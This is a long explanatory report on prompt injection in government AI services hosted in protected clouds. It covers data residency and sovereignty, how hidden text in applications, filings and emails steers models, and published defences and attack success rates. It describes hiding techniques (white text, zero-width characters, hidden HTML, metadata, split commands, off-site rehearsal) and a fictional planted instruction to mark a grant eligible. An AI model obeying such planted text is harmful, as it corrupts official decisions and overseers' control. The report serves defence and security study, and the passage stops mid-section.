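# Prompt injection in government AI systems hosted in protected clouds, and the limits of data sovereignty

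## How governments run hosted models on official documents

Prompt injection is an attack on a language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model depart from the task its operator set. A paragraph in a document that somebody asks the model to summarise can be enough, without a stolen password or a flaw in the server's software.

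Prompt injection is a particular concern for governments because public servants now run hosted models on official documents, some of them sensitive. The models often run in a protected cloud, which is isolated and accredited for sensitive government information, and often with a promise that the data will stay in the country. Those protections govern who can reach the machines and where the machines are located. They do not block a hostile paragraph that arrives inside a document the office requested.

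### What the model receives

To continue a text with a language model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Running a trained model this way is called inference. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A hosted model's weights are stored on a cloud provider's machines. The agency has no copy of them, so it sends text to the provider over a network and gets text back.

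The model's context is all the text it receives for one answer. It includes the system prompt, followed by the user's request and any documents the request concerns. The operator writes the system prompt once, as standing instructions that users normally never see. The model keeps no memory between calls, so anything it should take into account has to be in the context each time. The software around the model selects what goes in.

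When the relevant material is too long to include whole, or is somewhere in a large collection, the software can use retrieval, which searches for passages relevant to the request and copies them into the context. GovAI, the Australian government's shared AI service, has a small demonstration of this in a procurement assistant that has the Commonwealth Procurement Rules loaded in advance and answers questions about them with citations.

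A tool is a function that the model can call, such as searching records or sending an email. To call one, the model writes a text request in an agreed format. Ordinary code recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the context for the next round of inference. A public chatbot at the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, is a simple example. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 translates each question into SQL, a language for querying databases, and the system runs that query against the agency's workforce data. Users can open a panel to see the exact query, a useful feature that few systems offer.

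### One application, from upload to decision

A fictional grants office in an Australian department uses a hosted model to summarise applications, check whether they are eligible and route the files to the right queue. The model runs in an onshore cloud region accredited to PROTECTED, the Australian classification just below SECRET, and at first has no tools. Most parts of this example have counterparts in the real systems described later.

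A charity sends in a forty-page PDF containing a form, a project plan, a budget and two letters of support. The programme requires applicants to be registered not-for-profits, ask for at most $250,000 and finish the project within two years.

The office's application stores the uploaded file and extracts its text, which can differ from what a person sees on the screen. A PDF mostly records which characters go where on a page, so extraction software has to rebuild the running text from their positions. Scanned pages have to go through character recognition first. White letters on a white background, which the official can't see, come out as ordinary text.

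Next, the software assembles the context. It starts with the system prompt (summarise the application in 200 words, check it against these conditions, choose a queue), adds the request for this particular file, and then pastes in the charity's text, usually with markers showing where the document starts and ends. The model receives the office's instructions and the applicant's text as a single sequence of tokens.

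The context then goes to the model. In Australia it might pass through a government gateway, which GovAI's *What is the Model Brokerage service?* describes. The agency's software sends its request to one central address along with a secret key. The gateway authenticates the request, checks the agency's permissions and passes the text to the chosen model, and the response returns by the same route. The gateway encrypts the traffic and accepts it only from internet addresses that the agency has registered. It logs every call, but by default it records only metadata (the time, the model and the number of tokens). An agency can later check what a suspicious application contained, or what the model wrote about it, only if it had asked for fuller logging or kept its own logs.

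The grants office asks for structured output, so the model returns a short record with named fields. These hold the summary, a verdict on each condition, an overall result ("eligible", "ineligible" or "unclear") and the name of a queue. Ordinary code can check that the overall result is one of the permitted words, but it can't verify that the result is correct. The code then moves the file to the named queue. So even a system without tools affects how the office handles an application, since a file in the "ineligible" queue may wait longer, or go to a more junior officer, than a file in the "assessment" queue.

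In the last step, an official sees the summary, the verdicts and a link to the original PDF, and makes the decision. This step gives more protection the more often the official opens the PDF. But the office bought the system so that its staff would read less, and it saves no time if they always have to go back to the forty-page original.

Some months later, the office gives the model a record search, so that it can look up an applicant's earlier grants, and an email function, so that it can ask applicants for missing documents. When an application had no audited accounts, the model used to write a note to the official. Now it can search the department's files for last year's accounts and, if it finds none, email the charity. The context for that one file may contain the applicant's text, internal records about the applicant and possibly records about others that the search turned up, and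 the model can now send text outside the department. Later sections deal with the problems that arise from combining these additions, each of which is sensible on its own.

### Australian systems

The Attorney-General's Department is the closest real match for the classification level. According to iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*, the department set up Microsoft's Copilot Chat and Google's NotebookLM, an assistant for questioning a set of documents, in cloud tenancies that it controls. Staff may use both on data up to PROTECTED. Antony Spence, an assistant secretary there, said staff lost interest in earlier tools because those could take only public information, and their actual work involved other data. Officials have little use for a model that isn't allowed to process official files, which is probably the main reason governments are moving towards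 using models on more sensitive material.

Spence also said that staff must verify what the tools produce and take responsibility for the result, and that the department makes no automated decisions. He acknowledged that its guardrails are policy rather than technical ones. He said staff report anomalies, such as a tool giving someone access to more data than they expected.

Whether staff may put sensitive information into an AI product depends on the particular deployment. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes Department of Finance guidance from March and April 2026 that bars staff from putting sensitive or protected information into Copilot Chat. The Attorney-General's Department runs the same product at PROTECTED. Finance allows such information only in the fully licensed Copilot, in the mode that runs inside the department's own systems, and only for a registered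 use.

Finance also runs GovAI, whose best-known part is GovAI Chat, an assistant for the whole Australian Public Service. Staff can upload files, choose among several models, and draft or summarise documents. *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) describes a chat interface, system prompts in line with government policy, and a layer that routes requests to models in Australian data centres on Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The assistant can draw on both uploads and a list of trusted websites, such as those under .gov.au, so text reaches the model's context by at least two routes.

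GovAI Chat is still a trial. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary hearings in May, gave 28 April as the start date of the first trial, with room for 5,000 participants, and planned for up to 20,000 in the second. It listed accreditation for PROTECTED information as expected in the third quarter of 2026. By July the stated intention was to support PROTECTED data from late 2026. The second trial opened on 27 July, and in November GovAI still limited it to public information and OFFICIAL information, the level for routine government business. Files like those of the fictional grants office therefore still cannot be used in GovAI Chat.

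An agency that wanted to build the grants system itself could use GovAI Hosting, which gives each agency an isolated Azure or AWS account with models and development templates. Eight agencies were using it in May 2026. As of June, it offered a sandbox for synthetic and public data and a second environment for data up to OFFICIAL: Sensitive, one step below PROTECTED. The security assessment of the second environment was still under way. The gateway described earlier runs on infrastructure that supports PROTECTED data. Agencies using either service are responsible for putting suitable guardrails into their own applications. The team that writes the grants software therefore has to provide much of the defence against prompt injection, however well Finance secures the platform.

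GovAI has built a tool similar to the eligibility check, called Assessment Assistant, which reviews a submission against set criteria and gives staff initial observations. It is a demonstration and is not accredited for material with any protective marking.

The Digital Transformation Agency has tested a language model on supplier applications to Digital Marketplace 2, through which government buys IT labour and consulting. The marketplace attracts around 20,000 applications. Suppliers submit case studies of past work, and two officials independently rate each one from one to five. Ratings within one point of each other count as agreement. iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews* reported a proof of concept in which the model replaced one of the two officials on 268 past applications. The model and a human agreed 84 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent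 for two humans. The average gap between ratings was 0.76 points with the model and 0.92 without it.

These results are respectable for a small test, and the agency planned a larger one on 6,448 applications. But suppliers wrote the case studies in the sample for human assessors and had little reason to write for a machine. Once suppliers know that a model gives one of the two ratings, some will have reason to tailor their case studies to it, and agreement on old files can't show how the model would rate those.

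The agency's safeguards limit the effect of a bad rating. Pollock (2025) reported in *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* that every AI score would have a human score beside it, and that the model could neither mark an application as unsuccessful nor judge value for money. If the two scores differed widely, or if the case study was rated unacceptable, the agency would discard the AI score and bring in a second person. An inflated AI score would therefore count only if the human score was close to it. In October 2025 this was still a plan, with a live round to follow.

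### American systems

The American products are closer to the second version of the grants office, in which the model has tools. Claude for Government, from the AI company Anthropic, entered public beta in July 2026 and has since become generally available. It runs in an environment authorised at FedRAMP High, the strictest of the three main levels in the US federal programme for assessing cloud services. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms* noted that administrators can restrict models and control external connections. Anthropic is also offering government customers early access to Claude inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with a beta version for Outlook. The Outlook version puts Claude in a mail program that holds text from strangers and can be used to reply to them.

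Agencies can also get Anthropic's models through Amazon. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced that three models became available on 30 November 2026 to approved government security teams in AWS GovCloud (US), a separate part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. The models are offered there for finding software flaws, but the hosting arrangement is the same, with a supplier's model running on a cloud company's machines inside a government enclosure.

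MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) reported that Google launched the product as a preview on 20 October, with the federal health department and the state of Missouri among the first users. It compares vendors' proposals with the terms of a tender, identifies gaps in vendors' qualifications and drafts documents to support the contracting decision. It can also process pay stubs, tax forms and leases that citizens send in. Google said that prompts and outputs stay within the agency's cloud perimeter and that connections to agency systems inherit the existing access rules. These assurances are useful, but they don't cover instructions that a vendor might have written into a proposal.

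OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* describes a statewide agreement that gives California's state and local agencies discounted use of ChatGPT Enterprise, its standard product for organisations. The personnel agency's chatbot is in public testing. FedScoop (2026) reported that the US Senate had authorised ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for official Senate data, the first such tools approved under a 2025 governance framework. Each Senate office sets its own policy, so the authorisation doesn't show how much any office uses the tools.

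### Residency, sovereignty and control

Official descriptions of these systems tend to conflate promises about data residency, data sovereignty and provider control. Data residency is a provider's commitment to store data, process them, or both, in a particular country or region. Data sovereignty means that only a state's own law and institutions decide who may access its data. Provider control is the power of a model's supplier, or of the supplier's government, to change, monitor or withdraw the model.

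iTnews' *Gov quietly launches onshore instance of GPT-4o for APS* reported that selected agencies had gained access to a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o running inside Australia. An agency using it can satisfy a residency rule, because the text is sent to and processed in an Australian data centre. But OpenAI made the model and Microsoft's cloud runs it. Both companies are American and subject to American courts and authorities wherever their servers are, so Australian institutions are not the only ones with a say over access. The agencies also don't hold the model's weights, so they can use it only as long as its suppliers keep offering it, and only in the versions the suppliers choose to host in Australia. GovAI warns its customers that new versions may reach the Australian-hosted service late.

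The Department of Finance's *Introducing the APS AI Plan* promises "secure, sovereign AI tools" and describes GovAI Chat as operating within Australian Government infrastructure, with all data in Australia and under government control. OECD's *GovAI Chat* (2026), an entry in a register of national AI policies, more carefully describes the infrastructure as onshore and belonging to vendors that comply with the government's hosting certification scheme. It also says the GovAI team was still working out which models it could include while keeping a focus on security and sovereignty. Finance told iTnews, for *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*, that every model in the chat service must be hosted in Australia and process data only there. The suppliers at that point were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Writer and Mistral, none of which is Australian.

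## How text in a document becomes an instruction, and how well models resist

A model hosted in Canberra processes the charity's application the same way as one hosted in Virginia. In both places, the model receives the grants office's instructions and the forty-page application as one sequence of tokens, and any sentence in that sequence can affect the answer.

### One sequence of tokens

Suppose the charity asks for $400,000, well over the programme's limit, and somebody has added a paragraph in white text to page 31 of the PDF. The paragraph contains an instruction for an AI system to record every condition as met. The extraction software copies it with the rest of the text. The context now contains two instructions about the eligibility check, one from the office and one from page 31.

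The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises those lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, in proportions that depend on the text and on the model's training. This is how a verdict at the end of the sequence can depend on a sentence many pages back. The next-token probabilities come out of the last layer. If s is the system prompt, u the user's request and d the document, the model calculates

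P(next token | s, u, d)

as one function of all three joined together. No step in the calculation checks whether the author of d had the authority to give orders.

When the model reaches the field for the overall result, it assigns probabilities to "eligible", "ineligible" and "unclear". For a clean application asking for $400,000, "ineligible" might get 97 percent (the figure is invented). The paragraph on page 31 changes the numbers used in that calculation and may make "eligible" the most likely result. The attacker has run no code on the server, and the gateway logs an ordinary request. The office's software confirms that the result is one of the three permitted words and moves the file to the assessment queue.

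Models respond to instructions in documents because developers train them to respond to instructions in general. They learn from many examples of requests paired with good answers, and so tend to comply with text that looks like a request. Chat software also marks each message as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and training gives these markers considerable influence. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, whose wording, position and repetition also affect the model's response.

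Developers can't train a model to ignore every command it finds in a file, because users sometimes want it to follow those commands. For example, an official might upload a form and ask the model to fill it in according to the notes on the back.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reported the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. Fogel said no mechanism reliably enforces privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content. He also said the consequences have grown, because an injection that once produced a bad answer can now cause a model with tools to take a series of actions.

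### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the system. A member of the public could try this on the US personnel agency's workforce chatbot. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model will process later, and an innocent user triggers the attack. The charity in the example can attack the grants office's system this way without having an account on it.

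The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. It showed that text planted on a web page could steer chat assistants, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, when they processed the page for somebody else. Until then, most people had assumed the attacker was the user. The paper also pointed out that once an application fetches outside material, anyone who can write that material can try to control the application.

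Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, described a more recent attack, demonstrated by the security researcher Michael Bargury, that begins with a document shared to the victim's Google Drive. The document looks like a company policy on meetings but also contains about 300 words of instructions for ChatGPT, in white text at size one. In Bargury's video, the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting.

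People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its developer's safety rules, for instance by producing instructions for a weapon. Official definitions don't always make the distinction clear. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, defines prompt injection as an attempt to insert malicious instructions or hidden commands into an AI system, and lists jailbreaking among its possible results. Its case study is "Do Anything Now", a well-known prompt that users typed into ChatGPT themselves to get around its restrictions.

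The distinction matters in practice for a government office. Developers put a lot of work into training models to refuse harmful requests, but that training gives a model little reason to refuse an injection that asks for the word "eligible", which is harmless and which the grants system produces every day.

### Why the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent

SQL injection, a similar attack, has troubled websites for nearly thirty years and has a proper fix. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against applying experience with SQL injection to prompt injection. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many colleagues with a background in web security assume the two are conceptually similar.

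SQL injection happens when a program builds a database command by pasting someone's input into it. For example, the grants office might have a search box for charities' names, with software that inserts whatever the user types into a line of SQL. If a "name" contains the right punctuation followed by more SQL, the database treats the extra text as part of the command. It might then return every record in the table, or delete them.

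With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with an empty slot where the name will go. The database parses the command, and this parsing fixes the operations it will carry out. The database then takes the name as a value to compare with the names on file, so nothing in the name can become a command. This holds for every possible input, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate or recognise attacks.

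The software inserts the document into a prompt template before the model does anything, and the model then processes the whole text in the same way. The template has a slot for the document, much as a parameterised query has a slot for data, but the model has no earlier stage at which it fixes the office's instructions so that the document can't change them. David C wrote that inside a language model there is only ever "next token", and concluded that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

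He suggested thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead. The term describes a program that a user with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. The computer scientist Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

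Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it use the requester's own permissions for each request. A language model is harder to fix because it cannot reliably identify whose request it is carrying out. David C called such models "inherently confusable". He wrote that if a model can call tools, designers should assume an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the grants office's second version, that means a stranger could search the department's records and send email in its name. His main recommendation is to limit the system's actions with ordinary code, for example by reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The section on system designs covers this approach.

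SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and defaults improved only after years of breaches. David C expects a similar wave if organisations build language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. The comparison may be too hopeful, because web developers in 2010 had a complete fix available and only needed to adopt it.

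### Whether it follows that nobody can fix it

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has since taken a position like the NCSC's. In September 2026, iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that view and the agency's advice to put controls in the harness. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had defined a harness as the layer of software around one or more models that handles planning, tool use and the checking of outputs. The agency has also issued guidance on harnesses. Its announcement, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, covers their influence on security, governance and operational risk.

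In the grants office, the harness is the code that extracts the text, assembles the context, checks the fields and moves the files, so the advice is mainly for the agency's own programmers.

The two agencies' published claims differ in strength. David C wrote that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated, while the iTnews headline has no such qualification. Both claims rest on the premise that models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, which supports some versions of the conclusion much better than others.

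The available evidence clearly supports the claim that nobody can offer a guarantee against prompt injection like the one parameterised queries provide against SQL injection. Evidence that a model resists attacks therefore has to come from testing. If n independent attacks all fail, a standard statistical rule puts the 95 percent upper limit on the true success rate at about 3/n, so 300 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of 1 percent. Even that limit applies only to attacks resembling those in the test, and a real attacker may use different ones.

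The premise doesn't show that every future model will be easy to hijack, because training can make a behaviour very reliable without any mechanism that enforces it. Language models, for example, rarely make grammatical mistakes even though they have no built-in grammar checker. But the comparison is imperfect because attackers search for inputs that defeat a model's resistance to injection, whereas nobody spends weeks looking for the rare input that ruins its grammar.

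The premise also describes today's models, and researchers are trying to change them. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) altered a model so that tokens from data have a different numerical representation from tokens in instructions. Ordinary software applies the change, so an attacker can't fake it through the text they write. They found that the change helped models separate instructions from data. But the model still has to learn how to use this signal, and what it learns can fail.

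A better argument for pessimism, which would hold even with a new architecture, is that the grants office needs the charity's text to influence the answer. In a parameterised query, the name can affect the result only by matching or failing to match a record, but nobody can specify in advance all the ways in which forty pages may properly influence a summary. An application might state that the charity's registration is pending and that the programme's rules treat pending applicants as registered. This is partly evidence and partly an instruction about how to apply the rules. Even a perfect label showing that the charity wrote it wouldn't settle how much weight it deserves.

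The US standards agency NIST has published a more sweeping claim by one of its researchers, Apostol Vassilev. He used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a finite set of statements can establish, to argue that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. His claim covers all attempts to make a model disregard its rules, including jailbreaks, but it concerns only whether a successful prompt exists, not how long an attacker would need to find one. That time matters to an office choosing a system, because an attack that takes a century to find poses far less risk than one that takes an hour.

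It is safest for offices to plan for some injections to succeed. David C added that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US agencies CISA and NSA, also asked organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. The grants office could follow this advice quite easily by having applicants type the amount into a web form. One line of ordinary code would then check it against $250,000, and a paragraph on page 31 couldn't change the outcome.

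### Training a priority order

One way developers can make a model more resistant is to train it to give some sources of instructions priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), describes this method. The operator's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, then text from tools and other outside sources.

The researchers generated training examples in which lower-ranking text conflicts with higher-ranking instructions. In those cases, the model should answer as if the conflicting text were absent. They also included lower-ranking requests that fit the operator's purpose, which the model should still follow. This training changes the model's weights but not its input. The model became considerably more resistant, even to some types of attack missing from the training examples, but also somewhat more likely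 to refuse harmless requests.

This defence depends on the model detecting a conflict. An attacker can avoid an obvious conflict by presenting the hostile paragraph as a clarification of the office's own rules. Training also covers only a sample of possible attacks, so the model's behaviour on very different wording is hard to predict.

The application's programmers can also weaken the defence by accident, even when the model is well trained, because the ranking depends on which part of the conversation the text arrives in. If the grants software pastes the charity's PDF into the same message as the official's request, which is an easy way to build it, the whole document gets the rank of a user.

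### Marking untrusted text

The office's software can also make the untrusted part of the input look different from the rest. Hines, Lopez, Hall and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft, tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The simplest puts special markers before and after the document. Another replaces the spaces between words with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text. The third converts the document into an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, which a capable model can still decode. In each case the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

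In one set of experiments, attacks succeeded more than half the time when outside content was unmarked and less than 2 percent of the time with the better marking methods. Marking adds little overhead, and David C recommended it to make attacks harder and said that even simple tags around outside content can help.

An attacker who can guess the closing marker can copy it into the document, so that the text after it seems to come from the office. Software can prevent this by choosing a random marker each time or by removing copies from the file. A mark that runs through the whole text is harder to fake. But with any of these methods, the model still has to process the document's content to summarise it, and that content can still be persuasive. Weaker models also make mistakes when decoding encoded text, so using encoding with them is a poor choice for an office that needs accurate summaries.

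### Screening classifiers

A screening classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that scores incoming text for signs of an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the document, removes the suspicious passage or sends the file to a person to review. The main model never receives what the classifier stops, so screening can work even when the main model would have followed the injected instruction.

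The simplest screens search for known phrases. David C advised caution about these because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Trained classifiers can recognise a wider range of wording, but they are also models that learned from examples, and an attacker can look for text that the classifier scores low but that still affects the main model.

False alarms are also a problem, especially when attacks are rare. Suppose ten of the 20,000 or so applications to Digital Marketplace 2 contain an injection, and a classifier catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest applications. It would flag about 200 honest suppliers and nine or ten attackers, so about one flag in twenty would be correct. Staff who keep opening harmless files will probably start clearing flags without much thought. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but let more attacks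 through. Some honest suppliers would be especially likely to be flagged, such as a security firm whose case study describes its work on prompt injection.

A classifier also has little to detect when a document contains false information but no instructions. The later section on the municipal study covers this problem.

An office can and should use all of these defences together. If a classifier misses 10 percent of attacks and the model follows 10 percent of those it receives, 1 percent of attacks would succeed, provided the failures are independent. Often they are not, because an attacker who tests against the whole system keeps the wording that both gets past the classifier and works on the model.

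### What happened when researchers adapted their attacks

Many published defences stop most of the attacks they are tested against, but the tests usually use a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs an attack for the specific defence and revises it until it works, as a determined attacker would.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

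Every type of defence described above failed. Marking the untrusted text, which had worked well against fixed attacks, failed more than 95 percent of the time. A model trained specifically to resist injection failed at a similar rate. The best of four screening classifiers let 71 percent of attacks succeed. In a competition the researchers organised, with more than 500 participants and a $20,000 prize, human attackers defeated every defence they faced.

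These results are bad news for anyone relying on a single product, although the attackers could try many times and see what happened after each attempt. A charity that submits one application and hears back four months later would find an attack much harder. The study shows that the defences fail under sustained attack, but not how often an ordinary applicant would get past them.

The results also count against Chu's (2026) claim, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, that filtering inputs and outputs "covers" a model that takes one input and gives one output. Chu wrote that the serious difficulties begin with agents, which use tools and keep memory. Agents do add risks, but the grants office's first version takes one input and gives one output, and its main protection would be filters of the kind that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

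### Published rates for particular models

Developers now publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. The figures are hard to compare because developers choose different attacks and allow different numbers of attempts.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest public test, a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break the rules of their deployment, and more than 60,000, or about one in thirty, succeeded. But nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently more resistant.

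Gray Swan also ran a benchmark of especially strong attacks, which Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A single attempt succeeded against that model 4.7 percent of the time. The rate rose to 33.6 percent when the attacker had ten attempts and 63 percent with a hundred. Attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with rates between 12 and 13 percent for one attempt and around 90 percent for a hundred.

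If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 4.7 percent, this gives 38 percent for ten attempts, which is close to the measured figure, and 99 percent for a hundred, which is far above the measured figure. The gap probably arises because the model resists some attack goals very well and others badly, so further attempts at a well-defended goal add little to the chance of success. The success rate of attacks on the one task an agency cares about can therefore be higher than the average.

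Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a model's resistance to prompt injection depends on the setting. In tests with an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, no attack succeeded when the model worked on code, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through the screen, with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without additional safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. An agency that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk in a system that clicks through web pages.

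OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reported scores above 90 percent for resisting known attacks placed in simulated emails and the results of tool calls. OpenAI acknowledged that these attacks came from the same body of data it had used in training, so the scores don't show how the model handles new attacks. The scores are useful for checking that a known weakness hasn't returned. A buyer who compared them with Anthropic's figures for 200 adaptive attempts would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's model was far safer.

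Both companies have since released newer models, which may well resist better. An agency should ask for results on the exact model version it will use, on tasks like its own, with the number of attempts stated.

The number of attempts that matters for the grants office is hard to determine, but the single-attempt rate probably understates the risk from an applicant who has prepared. An applicant normally gets one try per round, but the models in government services are mostly commercial products that anybody can rent. An attacker can build a rough copy of the grants system, using the programme's published eligibility conditions, and try hundreds of versions of the hidden paragraph before submitting the best one. Some attacks that work on the copy will fail on the real system, because the copy won't match the office's system prompt or its screening.

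Rehearsing an attack elsewhere also makes it harder to detect. David C advised organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can reveal them. If they practise elsewhere, those failures won't appear in the office's logs. GovAI's gateway wouldn't record the hidden paragraph on its default settings either.

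Published rates also leave out attacks that take effect long after the document arrives. Chu reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks building up across separate sessions, although researchers have demonstrated such attacks. One of them planted false entries in an agent's memory 98.2 percent of the time. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a few misclassified papers would be unlikely to explain finding no benchmarks at all. The grants office could face this problem even if its model has no special memory. If the office saves this year's applications and summaries in the department's records, a search of those records next year may copy a hostile paragraph into the model's context for a different charity's file.

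## Who can plant instructions in government files, and by what routes

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without breaking into a computer system, as FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, has warned its members. The attacker only has to get text into something the model will process, and part of a grants office's job is to accept text from strangers.

A threat model for a government office has four parts: the attacker, their access, the route and the aim. Access covers what the attacker can put into the office's files and what they know about the system. The route is how that material gets from the files into the model's context.

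### What each attacker can submit

An applicant may submit a form, a plan, a budget and letters of support, and the office has to consider them all. Applicants know the published eligibility conditions but not the system prompt. Announcements and press coverage often name the product, as they did for GovAI Chat, and knowing the product makes it easier to rehearse an attack.

Bidders for contracts send longer documents and have more money at stake. Tender documents usually set out the evaluation criteria, and losing bidders can often ask for a debriefing. A firm that bids several times a year therefore gets feedback that a one-off grant applicant doesn't.

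Courts must accept any filing that meets the formal requirements, and the other side gets a copy. An instruction that a litigant hides in a filing may therefore be meant for the court's model or the opposing lawyers' model, and the litigant may know very little about either.

Correspondents need only an email address to plant instructions. They can't be sure a model will process their message, but they can send a hundred variants for free.

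A foreign intelligence service can pose as any of these people, for example through a front charity. It can also take over a mailbox at a partner agency and spend months rehearsing an attack. It probably wants the department's information more than a $250,000 grant. No investigator has publicly attributed any of the cases below to such a service.

Staff and contractors can lawfully edit templates, guidance and case notes. They may know the system prompt and can test an attack on the real system. A filter that checks only incoming files would miss anything they write. Officials can also introduce an attack by accident when they save a web page or forward an email that contains one.

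Sending documents to the government is lawful, but courts in Brazil and the United States have punished people for hiding instructions in them. Such penalties should deter lawyers, who sign their filings and can lose their licences, but will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

### Routes into the context

The simplest route is visible text. A sentence in the project plan saying that assessors should treat the registration condition as met looks like clumsy drafting. It stays in the document when it is printed and passes any check for hidden text. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake betting site with an instruction for AI systems in plain view in the page footer, where few visitors look.

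Applicants can also plant instructions in form fields, because they write the contents even though the office designs the form. A free-text field leaves plenty of room for an attack, while one that accepts only a number leaves almost none. One command from a Brazilian court case was only 21 words long.

Attachments offer more space for instructions, and the applicant may not have written all of them. A letter of support containing hostile instructions can come from somebody the charity trusts. In December 2025 the security firm PromptArmor tested this route on Vincent, an AI assistant in a legal research platform whose customers include governments. The researchers disguised their text as a witness's quotation in a document. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, a user who asked for the document's quotations got a fake login screen that would send anything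 they typed to the attacker. The company behind Vincent fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it.

Files also contain text that people don't normally see. Badaró and Puppe (2025), in *'Prompt injection' no Judiciário*, warned Brazil's courts about invisible text, comments in web code, zero-width characters and a file's title and keyword fields. The extraction software determines whether metadata reaches the model, so the grants team should check what its own software copies. Unit 42 found one web page with 24 separate injection attempts. Some hid text by setting its size to zero or placing it off the screen, and others split a command into pieces so that a filter checking each piece would find nothing wrong. Many of these tricks also work in a PDF.

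Character recognition can pick up lettering in a scan or photograph even when it is too faint for a busy official to notice. After a litigant hid instructions for AI in his court filings, a Connecticut judge ordered him to file on paper from then on. According to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, the man pointed out that light grey text could still appear on the paper, which the court would then scan. He was right, although such text poses little risk to a court that doesn't run AI on filings.

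An email can carry an attack in its body, its formatting code or an attachment. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney) describes a laboratory test in which hidden formatting code took over an email summariser with no safeguards. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) adds that an attack may work without any input from the user. That could happen in the second version of the grants office if the model processed applicants' replies as they arrived.

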